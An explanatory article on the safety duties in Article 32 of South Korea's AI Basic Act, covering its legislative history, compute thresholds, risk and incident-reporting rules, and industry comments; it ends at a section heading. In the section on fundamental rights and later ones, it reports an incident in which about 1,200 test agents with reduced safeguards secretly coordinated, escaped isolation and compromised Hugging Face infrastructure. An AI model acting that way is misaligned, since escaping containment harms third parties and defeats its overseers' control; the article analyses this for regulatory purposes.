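# Safety duties for the most powerful AI systems in South Korea's AI Basic Act

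## What is South Korea's AI Basic Act?

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the country's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title, in one English translation, is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act deals with building up a national AI industry, through support for training data, data centres and start-ups, among other things. A smaller part puts duties on companies. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to manage risks across a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). MSIT both checks on these developers and promotes the AI industry.

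### A framework law and the rules beneath it

The AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act are the same law. Korean statutes of this kind are called *gibonbeop*, which English writers translate as "basic act" or "framework act". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "basic act" as the more literal translation.

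A framework law sets the direction of policy for a whole field, creates the bodies in charge and leaves most specifics to lower-level rules. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025) found that the AI Basic Act fits this description, with provisions on definitions, public bodies and support for industry but none on particular fields such as social security. 양 places the Act between a European model that stresses basic rights and an American one that stresses industry, and judges that it leans towards industry.

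The government has since made the Act the centre of its AI lawmaking. Under a scheme 서울신문 reported in November (*AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026), ministries should rely first on the Act and existing statutes, and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence. According to 조's *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026), Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, wants ministries to follow one direction when they draft or amend their own laws, so that companies can predict what is coming.

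Three layers of rules sit below the Act. The law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists them in order as the Enforcement Decree, Notices and Guidelines. In Article 32 of the Act, the National Assembly applied the safety duties above a certain amount of computing but did not set the amount. The Enforcement Decree, which the president issues, sets it at 10^26 operations. Notices are binding rules from the minister that set out working methods. The Notice text that the law firm BKL summarises covers how to identify, assess and reduce risks and how to submit the results. Guidelines are not binding and offer examples, forms and good practice.

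Who can change a rule depends on whether it is in the Act, the Decree or a Notice. Only the National Assembly can amend the Act, but the government can change the computing threshold by decree and the minister can rewrite a Notice. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government promulgated the Decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it and the Act took effect, and has since amended it once, on 20 July.

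### From nineteen bills to one Act

The first bill dates from July 2020, according to *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the Act's passage. Nine bills expired with the previous National Assembly in May 2024, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*. Members of the new Assembly had filed eleven bills by late October and nineteen by the time a committee merged them. Of the nineteen, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both sides jointly, according to the list of sponsors in Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

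Hardly any of the early bills dealt with very large models. Of the eleven under consideration in October, Lee & Ko singled out one, from Jeong Jeom-sig of the ruling People Power Party. It covered providers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) trained with more computing power than a threshold the government would later set by decree. The bill would have required these providers to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, which are nearly word for word the first two duties in Article 32.

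Four civil-society groups reviewed the same eleven bills clause by clause in a joint opinion, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터, 참여연대's *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), and found one other bill with anything comparable. Kim Woo-young's bill would have required companies to report on training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity for what it called high-risk general-purpose base models. The four groups approved of Jeong's safety duty but thought it too narrow, since general models would also make predictions and decisions that have little to do with generating text. The final Act covers AI systems in general, though the groups' opinion may not have been the reason.

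The core of Article 32, the Act's safety clause, was already in a ruling-party bill with almost the same title as the eventual Act. At the time, the groups thought most of the bills leaned towards promoting industry. This history suggests that the clause was not forced into a promotional law by critics of the industry.

The relevant committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The AI bill still reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, where members disagreed about its scope and about copyright in AI training data. Some also objected to a clause on fact-finding investigations that the merged bill had added. According to The Asia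 Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, MSIT replied that follow-up legislation could deal with the unresolved issues, and the committee passed the bill.

The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The vote showed overwhelming bipartisan support despite the turmoil, as Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, but it is weaker evidence that members agreed on the details. Kim Kyeong-man, the MSIT deputy minister for AI policy, later said, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect." He explained that the country needed a foundation on which to continue the discussion (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and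 allowed a year for preparation.

### What the Act is for, and how it is laid out

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is "to protect human rights and dignity" and to improve the quality of life, "while strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation). The article does not rank these aims or specify how to resolve conflicts between them. MSIT has put more emphasis on competitiveness. When the Act passed, the minister, Yoo Sang-im, welcomed it as a milestone on the way to South Korea becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. By January 2026, the ministry was telling reporters that the law was designed primarily to foster growth, with baseline safeguards alongside.

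The order of the chapters fits that description. The official English version, KLRI (2026), from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, runs as follows.

| Chapter | Matter | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| I | Purpose, definitions, scope | 1–5 |
| II | National AI plans, the presidential council, the AI Policy Center, the AI Safety Institute | 6–12 |
| III | AI technology and the AI industry | 13–26 |
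| IV | Ethics and trustworthiness, including the duties on companies | 27–36 |
| V | Funding, statistics, investigations | 37–41 |
| VI | Penalties | 42–43 |

Chapter III is the longest, with seventeen articles compared with ten in Chapter IV. Three of the seventeen have numbers such as 17-2, which shows that they were inserted later. They cover help with the cost of AI products and support for research institutes. The National Assembly passed the first substantial amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* describes the amendment as focused on AI adoption in the public sector and access for vulnerable groups.

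One provision that binds a developer may matter more to it than a dozen that let a ministry support companies. In Chapter IV, Articles 31 to 36 are aimed at companies, and only Article 32 is written specifically for the most powerful systems.

### Three groups of regulated AI

The Act has no list of banned uses. An early bill from Kwon Chil-seung would have prohibited some kinds of AI, but the merged bill dropped the ban. The Act sets duties for three groups of systems, and companies whose systems fall outside those groups have few obligations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* points out. The duties apply to "AI business operators", which include both firms that develop and provide AI and firms that offer products or services using someone else's AI.

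*Generative AI* is the group most people will meet. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), written by a lawyer, gives the example of an online shop that connects an outside supplier's large language model to its customer-service chatbot. The shop counts as an operator even though it did not build the model. It must tell customers in advance that the service runs on AI and mark the output as AI-generated. An employer does not become an operator merely because an employee summarises internal documents with the same model.

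Whether a system counts as *high-impact AI* depends on the field in which a company uses it and on its role in decisions. The Act lists fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A second lawyer's column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), gives an example from hiring. A program that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who drops out, so it is much more likely to fall under the high-impact duties than one that only corrects typing errors in CVs. It is unclear how far the category extends in practice. In January 2026 officials spoke of fully automated systems and said that no domestic service yet qualified, but 이 warns that putting a person's name on the final approval may not help a company whose staff simply copy the program's ranking.

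*High-performance AI* is the usual Korean label for the systems under Article 32, which are classified first by the amount of computing used to build them. If the language model behind the shop's chatbot is large and advanced enough, the company that developed the model may have to meet the Article 32 duties, even though the shop's customers only ask about late parcels. One model may therefore belong to all three groups.

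윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, describes the Act as setting graded duties instead of slowing AI development in general. The article appeared in September 2026, when American AI executives were calling for a slowdown, and presents the Act's rule for the most advanced systems as a danger line that South Korea had already drawn.

### Why count computing?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance a multiplication of two numbers. It is a running total, like the distance on a car's odometer, and should not be confused with the speed of a computer, for which engineers use a similar abbreviation. For large language models a common rule of thumb is

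training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take some 3,200 years over this. Ten thousand of them would take a little under four months.

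A lawmaker might care about training compute mostly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and capability itself is hard to define in a statute. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, and check it afterwards. MSIT's Guidelines accept several methods, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. Because this much computing is expensive, a high threshold also keeps small firms out of scope.

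Still, compute is only a rough measure of a system's ability. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and the total excludes the computing a model uses when it works on a user's problem. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists "blunt regulatory triggers" among the Act's structural flaws, and that criticism could apply to a single compute threshold. The Enforcement Decree adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. Because a system must meet all the conditions to be covered, the added two can exempt some systems above the compute threshold, but dangerous systems below it remain uncovered.

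### Was it a world first?

When the Act took effect, officials described its safety duties for frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) as the first in the world to be set in law. Kim Kyeong-man was more modest, telling reporters, "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world."

The broader claim that this was the world's first AI basic act also appeared in the Korean press. If that means the first comprehensive AI law, it is wrong, because the European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. MSIT's own press release of December 2024 called South Korea's Act the second in the world.

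South Korea's duties for frontier AI were not the first to take effect. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, including extra ones for models that pose systemic risk, began to apply on 2 August 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and South Korea's law followed three weeks later. South Korea enacted its law about eight months before California did, but after the EU.

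South Korea applies a technical threshold, while the EU regulates AI partly by its application, in fields like health care and recruitment. Jie reports this contrast as a reason for treating the Korean duties as different in kind, but the EU also requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, as 김 notes.

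The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models started only in August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026). But MSIT has deferred fines, and generally investigations, for at least the first year, so if the claim is about enforcement, South Korea would not qualify either.

South Korea can fairly claim to be the first country to put safety duties for the most powerful AI systems into national law, since the EU is a union of countries and California is a US state. At the time, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions for these duties to apply.

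## What must a developer do under Article 32?

If a model met those conditions, Article 32 would require its developer to manage risk, deal with safety incidents and submit the results to the minister. The article adds very little detail, and its third paragraph leaves the methods to a Notice from the minister.

MSIT does not seem to have finalised that Notice. It published one draft in September 2025 and took comments on another (the "Draft Notice") in August 2026. 김 described the Korean duties in a mid-November 2026 news article, relying on the Act and the Enforcement Decree without mentioning a Notice. This is weak evidence, since a news article could easily leave out a ministerial rule, but MSIT also does not seem to have announced a final version by early December.

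In the meantime, developers have MSIT's Guidelines on safety assurance, published on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, MSIT may revise them as the law, the technology or the risks change. The three duties are already law, but nearly all the specifics, including the deadlines for reporting an incident, are still advice or a draft.

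### Managing risk across the system's life

Eichen writes in a 2026 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that under the Guidelines a developer's programme should cover risks to life, safety and fundamental rights at every stage of the system's life. The developer should first look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

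Next, the developer assesses the risks it has found, considering factors such as how severe, likely and manageable a harm would be and how often it might occur. The assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams. The developer should document its assessments and update them every quarter.

To mitigate the risks, the developer ranks them by severity and likelihood and plans measures against each. Someone must then approve the plan, and the approval process should be more demanding for greater risks. Once the measures are in place, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether they worked.

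Suppose red-teamers find that a new model will write working code for breaking into a water company's control system. The developer might rate the severity as very high and the likelihood as moderate, because only skilled users could get the code to run. It might then watch for suspicious accounts, train the model to refuse such requests, and have a senior executive sign off on the plan. The red-teamers would try again, and they might still succeed one time in fifty. Eichen's account of the Guidelines doesn't cover whether the developer could then release the model, so the decision appears to stay with the company.

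The company can also choose which tests to run, how long to run them, and how to score likelihood. Its assessors can be its own employees, as long as they work outside the three teams that have an interest in the product.

The Guidelines list misuse and security weaknesses among the risks to look for. Eichen's account gives loss of control as an example of an incident, not as a risk to look for beforehand, but a developer that has to respond to it can hardly leave it out of its assessment. According to Baker Botts' summary, the September 2025 drafts also covered risks from a system's autonomy. These categories are so broad that, working from the same list, one developer could spend most of its effort on biased answers and another on cyberattacks.

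### Monitoring and responding to incidents

The second duty covers what happens when mitigation fails. Under the Guidelines, a developer should first write down its own criteria for a safety incident, then monitor continuously for incidents and early signs of them. Eichen's examples are harmful or illegal outputs, unintended exposure of personal or sensitive information, major malfunctions or loss of control, and physical or social harm from a system's outputs.

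A dedicated team should run the response. Like the risk assessors, its members should come from several disciplines and be independent of the company's business interests, and the team should be able to call on outside experts. The developer needs procedures for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and should train everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow them. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 drafts also called for companies to stop or roll back a problematic release where necessary and to notify users.

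Under the Guidelines, the developer should also tell MSIT within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident. Article 32 itself does not mention reports on individual incidents. If MSIT finalises the Draft Notice, the 24-hour report will become binding.

MSIT, whose main task is to promote the industry, appears to have tightened this deadline during drafting. Baker Botts' summary of the September 2025 draft gives seven days after a serious incident, whereas the January Guidelines and the August Draft Notice both start with 24 hours. This comparison assumes that the summary is complete.

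### Submitting the results

According to Eichen, a developer should send MSIT documentation of its risk management and its incident system within three months of determining that an AI system meets the conditions. The developer should submit an update within one month if a modification increases the risk or if it discovers a new risk. The September 2025 draft also called for yearly submissions after the first.

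The three months run from the finding that Article 32 applies, not from the system's release. A developer that makes this finding just before release could have its system on the market for most of three months before the ministry receives any paperwork. It could also submit early, but neither the Act nor the Guidelines, as Eichen describes them, require it to wait for a reply before release.

This makes the third duty closer to filing a tax return than to applying for a drug licence. It still has some value, because a company that has to send a ministry an account of its risks will probably write a more careful one, and officials can compare that account with what happened if there is an incident.

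### The Draft Notice's definitions and three reports

BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) includes the main definitions from the Draft Notice. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, is a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so Article 32 could one day apply to some of its members.

Under the Draft Notice, a risk is the chance of an infringement of someone's life, body or fundamental rights, taken together with how severe the harm could be. An AI-related safety incident is then a case in which a malfunction of an AI, or a similar cause, has either of two results:

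- a risk actually materialises, or
- serious harm to public safety arises.

A developer has to report such an incident in three steps. It must first report the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within seven days of that first report, it must describe its initial response. Within 15 days of the first report, it must describe how it has handled the incident, including the cause, the scale of the harm, what it has done to remove any remaining risk, and how it plans to prevent a recurrence. The Korean version of BSA's comments is the clearest on when the two later deadlines start.

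In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy up its patient records. A software company built the agent on a model that falls under Article 32. On Monday 5 April 2027, the agent deletes some allergy warnings, and a patient has a severe reaction to a drug. The hospital complains to the software company, which sends its logs to the model's developer at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The logs are strong evidence that the model was at fault. At 6 p.m. on Wednesday, the developer's engineers confirm the error by reproducing it.

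The dates depend on when the developer became "aware". If it uses the full 24 hours for its first report, they are as follows.

| Report | Aware on receiving the logs | Aware on confirming the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incident has occurred | Wednesday 7 April, 3 p.m. | Thursday 8 April, 6 p.m. |
| Initial response | Wednesday 14 April | Thursday 15 April |
| Results of handling | Thursday 22 April | Friday 23 April |

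On the first reading, the developer has to report three hours before its engineers are sure. If the deletion revealed a risk the developer had not known about, it may also have to send MSIT an updated risk submission about a month later.

The later deadlines slightly penalise prompt reporting. A developer that files its first report on the Tuesday evening must file its last by 21 April, a day earlier than if it had waited until Wednesday. A day is probably too little to change anyone's behaviour, but counting all three deadlines from the moment of awareness would remove the penalty.

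### Is "fundamental rights" too broad a trigger?

BSA agrees that the threshold for reporting should be high, but objects that the definitions do not make clear where it lies. For example, it is unclear whether an infringement of someone's "body" requires physical injury and, if so, how severe the injury must be. BSA is more worried about the reference to fundamental rights. Articles 10 to 37 of South Korea's constitution protect such rights, which include equality, freedom of occupation, privacy, honour and property as well as life and safety.

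BSA has a point about the wording. The incident definition requires serious harm in the half on public safety, but not in the half on a risk materialising. The definition of risk includes severity as something to measure, but sets no minimum. Under a literal reading, a chatbot's false statement about one private person might count as an infringement of that person's honour, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell MSIT. A popular system could produce many such statements in a day, and MSIT would then have to pick out the dangerous incidents from the trivial ones.

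MSIT probably does not intend this. According to Eichen, the Guidelines describe incidents as events with a *significant* impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. And Article 32 applies only to systems that could have broad and serious effects. But a company's lawyers will read the binding text more closely than the advisory Guidelines, and BSA notes that the Draft Notice does not explain how it relates to the Guidelines.

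BSA proposes listing specific severe harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. This would make the definition too narrow. A model that leaked the medical histories of a million people might cause no injury or property damage, but a safety regulator should probably still hear about it. The EU's definition of a serious incident, which BSA cites as a model of precision, includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying the word "significant" from the Guidelines into the Notice, with some examples, would solve most of the problem and keep rights in the definition.

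*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a real incident that is useful for testing both versions. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' cyber capabilities, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

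If Article 32 applied to the system, a developer would probably have to report this incident in South Korea under the Draft Notice, since officials could argue that the agents had infringed property or privacy rights, or seriously harmed public safety. Under a rule limited to BSA's three examples, it would depend on the size of the property damage. A law on the most powerful AI systems should surely require developers to tell the government about an escape by hundreds of agents, regardless of the property damage.

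Both versions also leave out near misses. If the developer had caught the agents just before they reached the internet, no risk would have materialised and no harm would have arisen, so the developer would have had nothing to report within 24 hours. The Guidelines do ask developers to monitor for early warning signs. A near miss might also reveal a new risk and lead to an updated submission within a month, but a month is slow if other developers' systems are about to do the same thing.

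### When does the clock start?

The 24 hours begin when the developer becomes aware that an incident has occurred. BSA asks whether a company becomes aware when it first suspects an incident, reasonably believes there has been one, or confirms it. It wants MSIT to choose confirmation.

The wording seems to rule out bare suspicion, because someone who suspects an incident is not yet aware that one has occurred. Choosing between reasonable belief and confirmation is harder. Requiring confirmation would spare the ministry false alarms, but it would also let a company delay its report by investigating slowly. The delay is a little over a day in the hospital case but could be much longer for a complicated failure, and other hospitals would keep using the agent in the meantime.

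Reasonable belief looks like the better choice, mainly because the first report does not have to explain much, and the cause and scale of the harm belong in the final report. A developer could tell MSIT on Wednesday afternoon that its model had probably deleted some allergy warnings, then correct the report on Thursday if the hospital's own software turned out to be at fault. MSIT would need to make clear that it will not penalize developers for reports that prove mistaken.

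BSA also argues that a developer may not know about an incident at a customer's site unless the customer tells it, and should not be responsible for failing to report what it could not reasonably have known. A developer can be unaware of an incident even when its own agents cause it, as in the July incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later, according to Perez. But the Draft Notice already seems to cover this, since the 24 hours start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

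The more serious problem is that nobody may tell the developer about an incident. In the hospital example, the software company could have kept the complaint to itself. BSA asks MSIT to specify who has to report, which would help, but it asks this to protect companies that did not know. It does not propose requiring companies that use a model to pass on what they learn. Without such a rule, the ministry may hear late, or never, about incidents in other companies' products.

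### Are the deadlines too short?

BSA considers both the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines too short. Its case against the 24-hour deadline is fairly weak. It argues that foreign rules allow much longer, which is mostly true, although California also requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also argues that reporting takes people away from dealing with the incident. This would be a good reason to keep the first report short, perhaps a one-page form, but a developer of this size that already has a dedicated response team should be able to send one within a day.

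The case against the 15-day deadline is much stronger. In that time a company has to find the cause, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and work out how to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026 and published its technical report 36 days later, on 26 August. The initial account described a single system straying in pursuit of its test objective. The later reports instead described hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board they had set up. A final report on the fifteenth day could well have given the wrong cause and based its plan to prevent a recurrence on it.

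BSA wants to replace the 15-day deadline with "as soon as practicable", but then MSIT could never be sure that a report was late. The ministry could instead keep the deadline, treat the report as provisional, and require the developer to correct it as the investigation continues.

BSA also wants developers to be able to rely on their existing procedures for security incidents, such as those based on ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard. Granting this request would take the ministry little effort. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 drafts already related the Korean duties to well-known frameworks, including the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST. Existing procedures would work well for a stolen password or an exploited software bug, but they may work less well when a model does something harmful without any intruder, so a developer would probably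 have to add to them.

### Would firms assess fewer risks so as to report less?

BSA argues that because an incident is a risk that has materialised, a company that has to report every incident, however minor, might assess a narrower range of risks. If so, the duty to report incidents would undermine the duty to assess risks.

Leaving a risk off its list should not legally excuse a developer from reporting an incident, because the Draft Notice defines risk by what could happen to people, not by what the company has listed. If a model causes a serious injury, the developer has to report it even if it had not foreseen the possibility. A developer that had never assessed the risk would be in a more awkward position, because its final report has to explain the cause and how it will prevent a recurrence.

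The incentive is stronger for monitoring. The 24 hours begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that does not look for incidents will become aware of fewer. A developer might keep its logs for a week instead of a year, or decide not to ask customers about failures. Article 32 requires monitoring, but it leaves so much of the design to the company that officials would find it hard to prove that a developer had deliberately made its monitoring weak.

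BSA gives no example of a company doing this, so the size of the effect is unknown. The obvious remedy, as for over-reporting, is to limit the 24-hour duty to significant harms. MSIT could also set a minimum standard for monitoring, though BSA does not ask for one.

### What Article 32 leaves out

Under Article 32, the results go to the minister. The developer does not have to publish anything, and the article gives the public no right to see the results. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, as 김 notes. The Korean rules do require companies with high-impact AI, such as a program that ranks job applicants, to put the main points of their risk management on their websites, according to Eichen. The developer of a far more powerful general model does not have to do this unless its system also counts as high-impact.

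Article 32 does not require an outside audit either. The independent assessors described in the Guidelines only have to be independent of certain teams within the company. Unlike California's law, the article does not protect employees who reveal that their company has hidden a risk. Such protection matters more because the submissions are not public, so a developer's own staff may be the only people who know if it leaves something out.

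Article 32 also gives MSIT no power to approve a system or block its release. MSIT can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a developer that has assessed its risks, set up an incident team and filed its documents has arguably not committed one, even if its model is dangerous. MSIT's best argument would be that a developer that releases a model with a known, grave risk has failed to "mitigate" it. It is hard to predict who would win such a dispute, because neither the Act nor the Guidelines seems to set a level of acceptable risk.

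Perez points out that another Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, does provide for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None of them fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. So South Korea is not unusual in leaving shutdown out of its main duties for powerful AI.

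Some lawmakers want to go further. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The bill's reasoning is that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate separate safety regime for high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). That understates Article 32, which is a separate, though thin, regime for powerful systems. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Such a limit might have allowed the agent in the hospital to flag an allergy warning as out of date but not to delete it.

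## Which AI systems do the duties reach?

Article 32 currently applies to any system that meets three conditions in the Enforcement Decree, and the company that built the system is usually the first to judge whether it meets them. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the government pick out the models it considers dangerous.

### Three conditions, and a common shortcut

According to 김, the conditions are at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, use of the most advanced AI technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

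Many summaries mention only the compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes high-performance AI as AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Baker Botts describes the September 2025 drafts as covering systems above that threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would mean a system could be covered because of its risk even if it fell below the threshold. The "or" is probably loose wording, because BKL's summary of the same drafts joins the conditions with "and".

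In its August 2026 comments, the software trade group BSA first explains that Article 32 governs AI that meets all three conditions, but a page later treats any AI above 10^26 FLOP as in scope. The Korean text has the same inconsistency, so it is not a translation error. The Decree requires all three conditions, and MSIT could not drop two of them in the Draft Notice because a notice ranks below a decree.

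The shortcut would give the wrong answer for a model that only composes music, even one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because such a model seems unlikely to do broad and serious harm. The shortcut will often give the right answer for a general model that writes code and answers questions about chemistry. A new model trained with that much compute would probably be near the state of the art and could plausibly do serious damage.

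But read literally, the Decree could let a system drop out of Article 32 just by ageing. Its condition, in BSA's translation, is that the AI is "constructed and operated" with the most advanced technology, and a leading model of 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. Millions of people could still be using that model then, and it would be no less dangerous than before. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with the best systems in the world or the best in South Korea, which matters for a Korean model that leads at home but trails abroad.

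### Who decides?

The developer first decides whether the duties apply to its system. MSIT's Guidelines include advice on whether the duties apply and to whom, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Jie reports that the ministry runs a support desk to help companies work out whether their systems are in scope. Neither the Guidelines nor the support desk gives a binding answer.

Companies can ask the government to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact and get an answer within 30 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*, a report on the draft Decree of November 2025. Article 33 of the Act provides this procedure for high-impact AI only.

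The condition about risk is awkwardly circular. Article 32 is partly meant to make developers find out what their systems could do, but a developer must already know something about that to tell whether it applies. A company that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon might sincerely report that it knows of no such risk and conclude that it has no duty to test.

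The best solution is probably to read "risk" as a plausible possibility for systems of that kind, rather than something the developer has already shown. MSIT could say so in the Notice. It could also add a presumption that a general-purpose model over the compute threshold meets the other two conditions unless its developer can show otherwise. In practice this would come close to BSA's shortcut, but the music model's makers could still argue that they are exempt.

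MSIT can disagree with a developer that judges its own system to be out of scope, and a court could presumably settle the dispute. But the ministry may not know there is anything to dispute, because Article 32 does not require the developer to report its judgment, and outsiders can seldom measure a model's training compute if the developer keeps the figures private.

Kim Sung-won's bill, as 안 describes it, would have officials instead of developers decide which models the duties cover, and might reach dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. But officials would need enough information to know which models to designate.

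### A total, not a speed

The Asia Business Daily's article wrongly expands FLOPs as "Floating Point Operations Per Second", though it then describes a total. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, mistakes the threshold itself for a rate, defining high-performance AI by a computational capability of 10^26 operations per second.

The abbreviations for total operations (FLOPs) and operations per second (FLOPS) differ only in a capital letter, but the 10^26 threshold in Article 32 refers to the total. An exascale supercomputer, the fastest class of machine in ordinary scientific use, performs about 10^18 operations a second. If the threshold were a speed, reaching it would take a hundred million of these machines, and Article 32 would never apply to anyone.

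### How close do models come?

The rule of thumb from earlier, compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, needs one adjustment for many recent models. They are built so that only some of their parameters work on any given token, and the formula should use only these "active" parameters. For a model with 32 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens,

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

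which is about a fiftieth of the threshold. To reach 10^26 at the same size, the developer would need some 520 trillion tokens. With the same 10 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters.

The Korean models with published figures fall well short of the threshold. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE around the start of 2026 as its entry in the government's national foundation-model project. It has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2, a well-known Chinese model that Moonshot released in July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both companies may have built larger models since, but to reach the threshold Moonshot would have needed more than thirty times the computing used for Kimi K2, and LG more than sixty times that used for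 K-EXAONE.

The leading American developers rarely publish either number, so outsiders estimate them from the size of the developers' data centres and the length of training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out that July. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but Grok 4 would fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

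That is hard to reconcile with MSIT's statements. In September 2025, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the 10^26 standard, though it expected some would soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In January 2026, the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria.

The ministry may have disregarded outside estimates. If so, a developer could avoid attention by not publishing its figures. Or by January the ministry may have been relying on the other two conditions, and thought that the models above the compute threshold were not advanced or risky enough. That would be a very demanding reading of those conditions, under which Article 32 would apply to few systems. The September statement, as reported, was only about compute, so the first explanation seems more likely to me, at least for September.

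MSIT does not seem to have announced a different view since. In September 2026 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote about the risks of advanced AI and the government's preparations under the Act, but 안's report of the post mentions no system that the ministry considers in scope. The January assessment is probably no longer true, since it is almost a year old and the ministry itself expected qualifying models to appear soon. Bae also announced plans for a project to build a frontier model, which could produce the first Korean system under Article 32 if it succeeds.

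### What goes into the total?

For a model far from the line, the method of counting hardly matters. For one close to it, the method could decide the case.

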